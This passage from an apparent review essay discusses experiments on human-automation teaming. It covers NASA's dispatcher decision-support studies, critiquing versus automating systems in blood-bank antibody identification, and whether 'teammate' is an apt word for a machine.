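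Johnson and colleagues preferred to list what the person and the computer need from each other at each step. Before a pilot approves a new route, for example, she needs the reasons for it and some indication of how confident the program is. The program needs any limits she wants to set and her approval, which is a hard requirement because the program cannot start without it. Other needs are soft, such as being told that a colleague is running late. The work can continue without such help but goes better with it, and Johnson and colleagues thought this kind of help separated great teams from good ones. The planner that the pilot could only accept or switch off met the hard requirement but none of the soft needs.

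Designers have adopted much of this vocabulary. *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023) abbreviates observability, predictability and directability as OPD. Ohio State University's *Human-Machine Teaming, Proactive and Anticipatory Safety, Visual Analytics, Systems Complexity Science* states that building such principles into a design improves the performance of the whole human-machine system. Supporting that claim requires experiments that compare such a design with an ordinary one.

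### NASA's ground station for dispatchers

NASA ran such a comparison while studying whether an airliner could fly with one pilot instead of two, with support from automation and someone on the ground. Battiste, Lachter and colleagues review six experiments from this project in *Human-Automation Teaming*. In the fourth, five dispatchers and five pilots used a program that recommended airports for flights in trouble. One participant could not always tell whether the program put weather, distance or time first, and so skewed their decisions "more toward a personal judgment".

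For the fifth experiment, the team redesigned the ground station to make the program behave more like a member of a crew. Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, in *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, explain how it would handle a sick passenger:

1. The dispatcher selects "medical emergency" from 13 prepared responses. A checklist appears, with her tasks in white and the program's in blue.
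2. The program gives extra weight to medical care and arrival time, and ranks the possible airports.
3. A table shows the reasons for the ranking. Cheyenne comes first because it has a trauma center three nautical miles from the airport. Denver's airport is closer to the aircraft, but the trauma center there is farther from the runway.
4. If the dispatcher thinks that landing quickly matters more, she moves a slider to change the weights, and the program ranks the airports again.
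5. Once she and the pilot agree on an airport, she sends him the route.

Four dispatchers and two airline pilots took part. After three and a half hours of training, each worked one 50-minute session with the team features and one without. In each session, they followed up to 30 aircraft and dealt with about six diversions. Without the team features, the program still ranked the airports, but participants had a paper checklist and no sliders or table of reasons. Strybel, Keeler and colleagues recorded how long the same participants took and where they looked in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming*. The table gives the averages, with ratings on a scale from 1 to 9.

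| Measure | With team features | Without | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that their own choices of airport were appropriate | 7.8 | 6.3 | 0.01 |
| Agreement that the program's recommendations were acceptable | 6.7 | 5.3 | 0.12 |
| Willingness to rely on the program without hesitation | 5.7 | 5.2 | 0.41 |
| Time for each change of flight plan | 101 seconds | 64 seconds | 0.026 |
| Part of that time spent looking at the program's recommendations | 54 seconds | 28 seconds | 0.009 |
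| Part of that time spent looking at displays other than the recommendations and the traffic map | 10 seconds | 16 seconds | 0.06 |

All six preferred the version with the team features and reported a lower workload with it. One said that no dispatcher would be comfortable making a decision "without knowing why".

They also steered the program, which is direct evidence that people will steer a machine if it is easy to do. When a fire broke out in an aircraft's lavatory, five of the six changed the weight on distance. Two changed the weights for bad weather at the destination, one for a fire in a wheel well and one for the medical emergency. The numbers probably differ because the preset weights suited some emergencies better than others and participants changed them only where they disagreed.

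It is much less clear that steering led to better decisions. Each change of flight plan took 37 seconds longer with the team features, a delay that matters when an aircraft is on fire. Strybel and colleagues asked whether the extra time had produced better solutions but left the question open. The participants' greater confidence does not show that it had, because people can be more confident in a bad choice.

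The share of time that participants spent on other displays, such as flight instruments and airport charts, fell from 21% to 9%. This is a possible warning sign, because Strybel and colleagues had suggested that time on these displays might indicate how much people were checking the recommendations. Perhaps participants needed the other displays less because the table of reasons collected the same information in one place. But the table may also have kept their attention on how the program represented the problem and away from evidence against it, much as the technician with the snapped wire could study an accurate explanation that left out the wire.

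With only six participants, a fairly large difference could easily miss statistical significance. The team features were also tested together, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the sliders from that of a more convenient checklist.

In the sixth experiment, twelve airline pilots used the program on a tablet in a flight simulator. Each flew three abnormal situations with the team features and three without. The pilots again preferred the team features, but their ratings of workload, trust and awareness of the situation did not differ. Battiste and colleagues wrote that the features produce more trust in automation when trust is appropriate and less when it is not, but the pilots' preferences cannot show that. A direct test would include some bad recommendations and count how many pilots accepted them with each version, as the flight planning experiment did with its storms over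 Texas.

### A comparison in the blood laboratory

Philip Smith, who led the flight planning project, also worked on an experiment that counted errors under two designs. *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology*, an older paper by Guerlain, Smith and colleagues that the journal put online in 2020, studied how medical technologists identify antibodies in a patient's blood. Hospitals need to know about these antibodies before a transfusion because some attack donated blood cells.

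The pilot study tested two versions of a computer program with 32 certified technologists. One version completed parts of the analysis on request. The other monitored technologists while they did the analysis themselves, and criticized their work. The first version led to 29% more errors than the second.

This result counts against the idea that directability is enough. The technologists controlled the program that led to more errors, since it did nothing until they requested it. But they could no longer notice anything odd for themselves in the parts of the work they handed over. The finding supports leaving the work with the person and having the machine look for mistakes. However, the study was small, and the percentage increase is hard to interpret without the underlying numbers, since nine errors instead of seven would also be an increase of 29%.

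A critiquing system also has to be useful on cases it cannot fully handle. Guerlain and colleagues included one such case in their experiment with AIDA, the critiquing system for the same task. Technologists who used AIDA still tended to do better on that case than those who worked without help, although this was only a trend. The researchers explained that people who do the task themselves have a basis for judging the computer's reasoning. The pilots who received the eastern route had less basis for judging it because they started with a finished answer.

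### Testing the pair

Good tests of joint performance are hard to run. Strybel and colleagues wanted future evaluations to include people with different levels of skill, both normal and abnormal situations, long periods of use and enough participants to detect a change. In a briefing for US defense evaluators, Wojton, Vickers and colleagues wrote that the human-machine teams then in development had never undergone test and evaluation.

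Researchers have since applied the idea to other kinds of flying. *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues, 2024) describes the design of an assistant for drones that help fight wildfires. In *Towards safe collaboration between autonomous pilots and human crews* (Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, 2024), people who were not pilots worked with an automated pilot on a simulated maritime surveillance mission. With one form of the automated pilot, they had to intervene to keep the aircraft from flying over places it should avoid. Comparing forms of automation on the same mission could help researchers find out which way of sharing control works, as long as they judge the results of the mission and not only the participants' opinions.

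The basic design questions remain open. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) presents levels of automation and patterns of teamwork as a shared language for designers, so the kind of scale that Johnson and colleagues criticized was still in use 15 years later. Forty years after his paper on the imaginary computer consultant, Woods was still asking how to design software agents that collaborate when disruptions arise (*When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, 2025).

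### Is "teammate" the right word?

Klein and colleagues' own conditions suggest an objection to calling a machine a teammate. The first item in *Ten challenges for making automation a 'team player' in joint human-agent activity* (2020) is that machine agents must fulfill the requirements of a basic compact, but a program cannot make an agreement as Alice and Bob could. Alice gave up some of her convenience so that Bob could follow her, and a route planner has no convenience to give up. It doesn't intend to help anyone, has no stake in whether the aircraft arrives, and can't be held responsible if the aircraft doesn't. The pilot and the dispatcher share legal responsibility for a flight's safety, and the planner cannot take any of it from them.

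The word could also mislead users. People expect a colleague to speak up when something is wrong, so a pilot who thinks of the autopilot as a colleague may wait for a warning that nobody programmed it to give.

Supporters of the term can reply that it describes how the work fits together and implies nothing about a machine's motives. Battiste and colleagues used it this way, writing that merely pairing a person with automation does not make a team, because a team also needs cooperation and coordination toward goals. They said their own program "only mimics intelligence", because programmers had supplied everything it presented. Their rules left responsibility with the person, and only the person could carry out the final action.

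This reply is good enough for designing and testing machines. Researchers can check whether an autopilot gives notice before it disconnects, and they don't have to decide whether it meant to be considerate. The duties in the compact then fall on the people who build the machine, who can be held to them. But there is still a danger that users will take the word literally, and the NASA experiments did not compare people who thought of the program as a teammate with people who thought of it as a tool.

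The reply also becomes harder to defend when a machine has authority over a person. Shively and colleagues imagined a flight approaching Washington whose only pilot turns toward the White House, less than 30 seconds away. The automation warns him, locks him out of the controls and corrects the course. The dispatcher can give control back to the pilot but does not. A fully directable machine would have obeyed the pilot, so safety here depends on limiting what he can direct it to do. Shively and colleagues' diagram of teamwork showed this reversal of command as only a subtle change in one link, so they concluded that they needed to add authority to the diagram.
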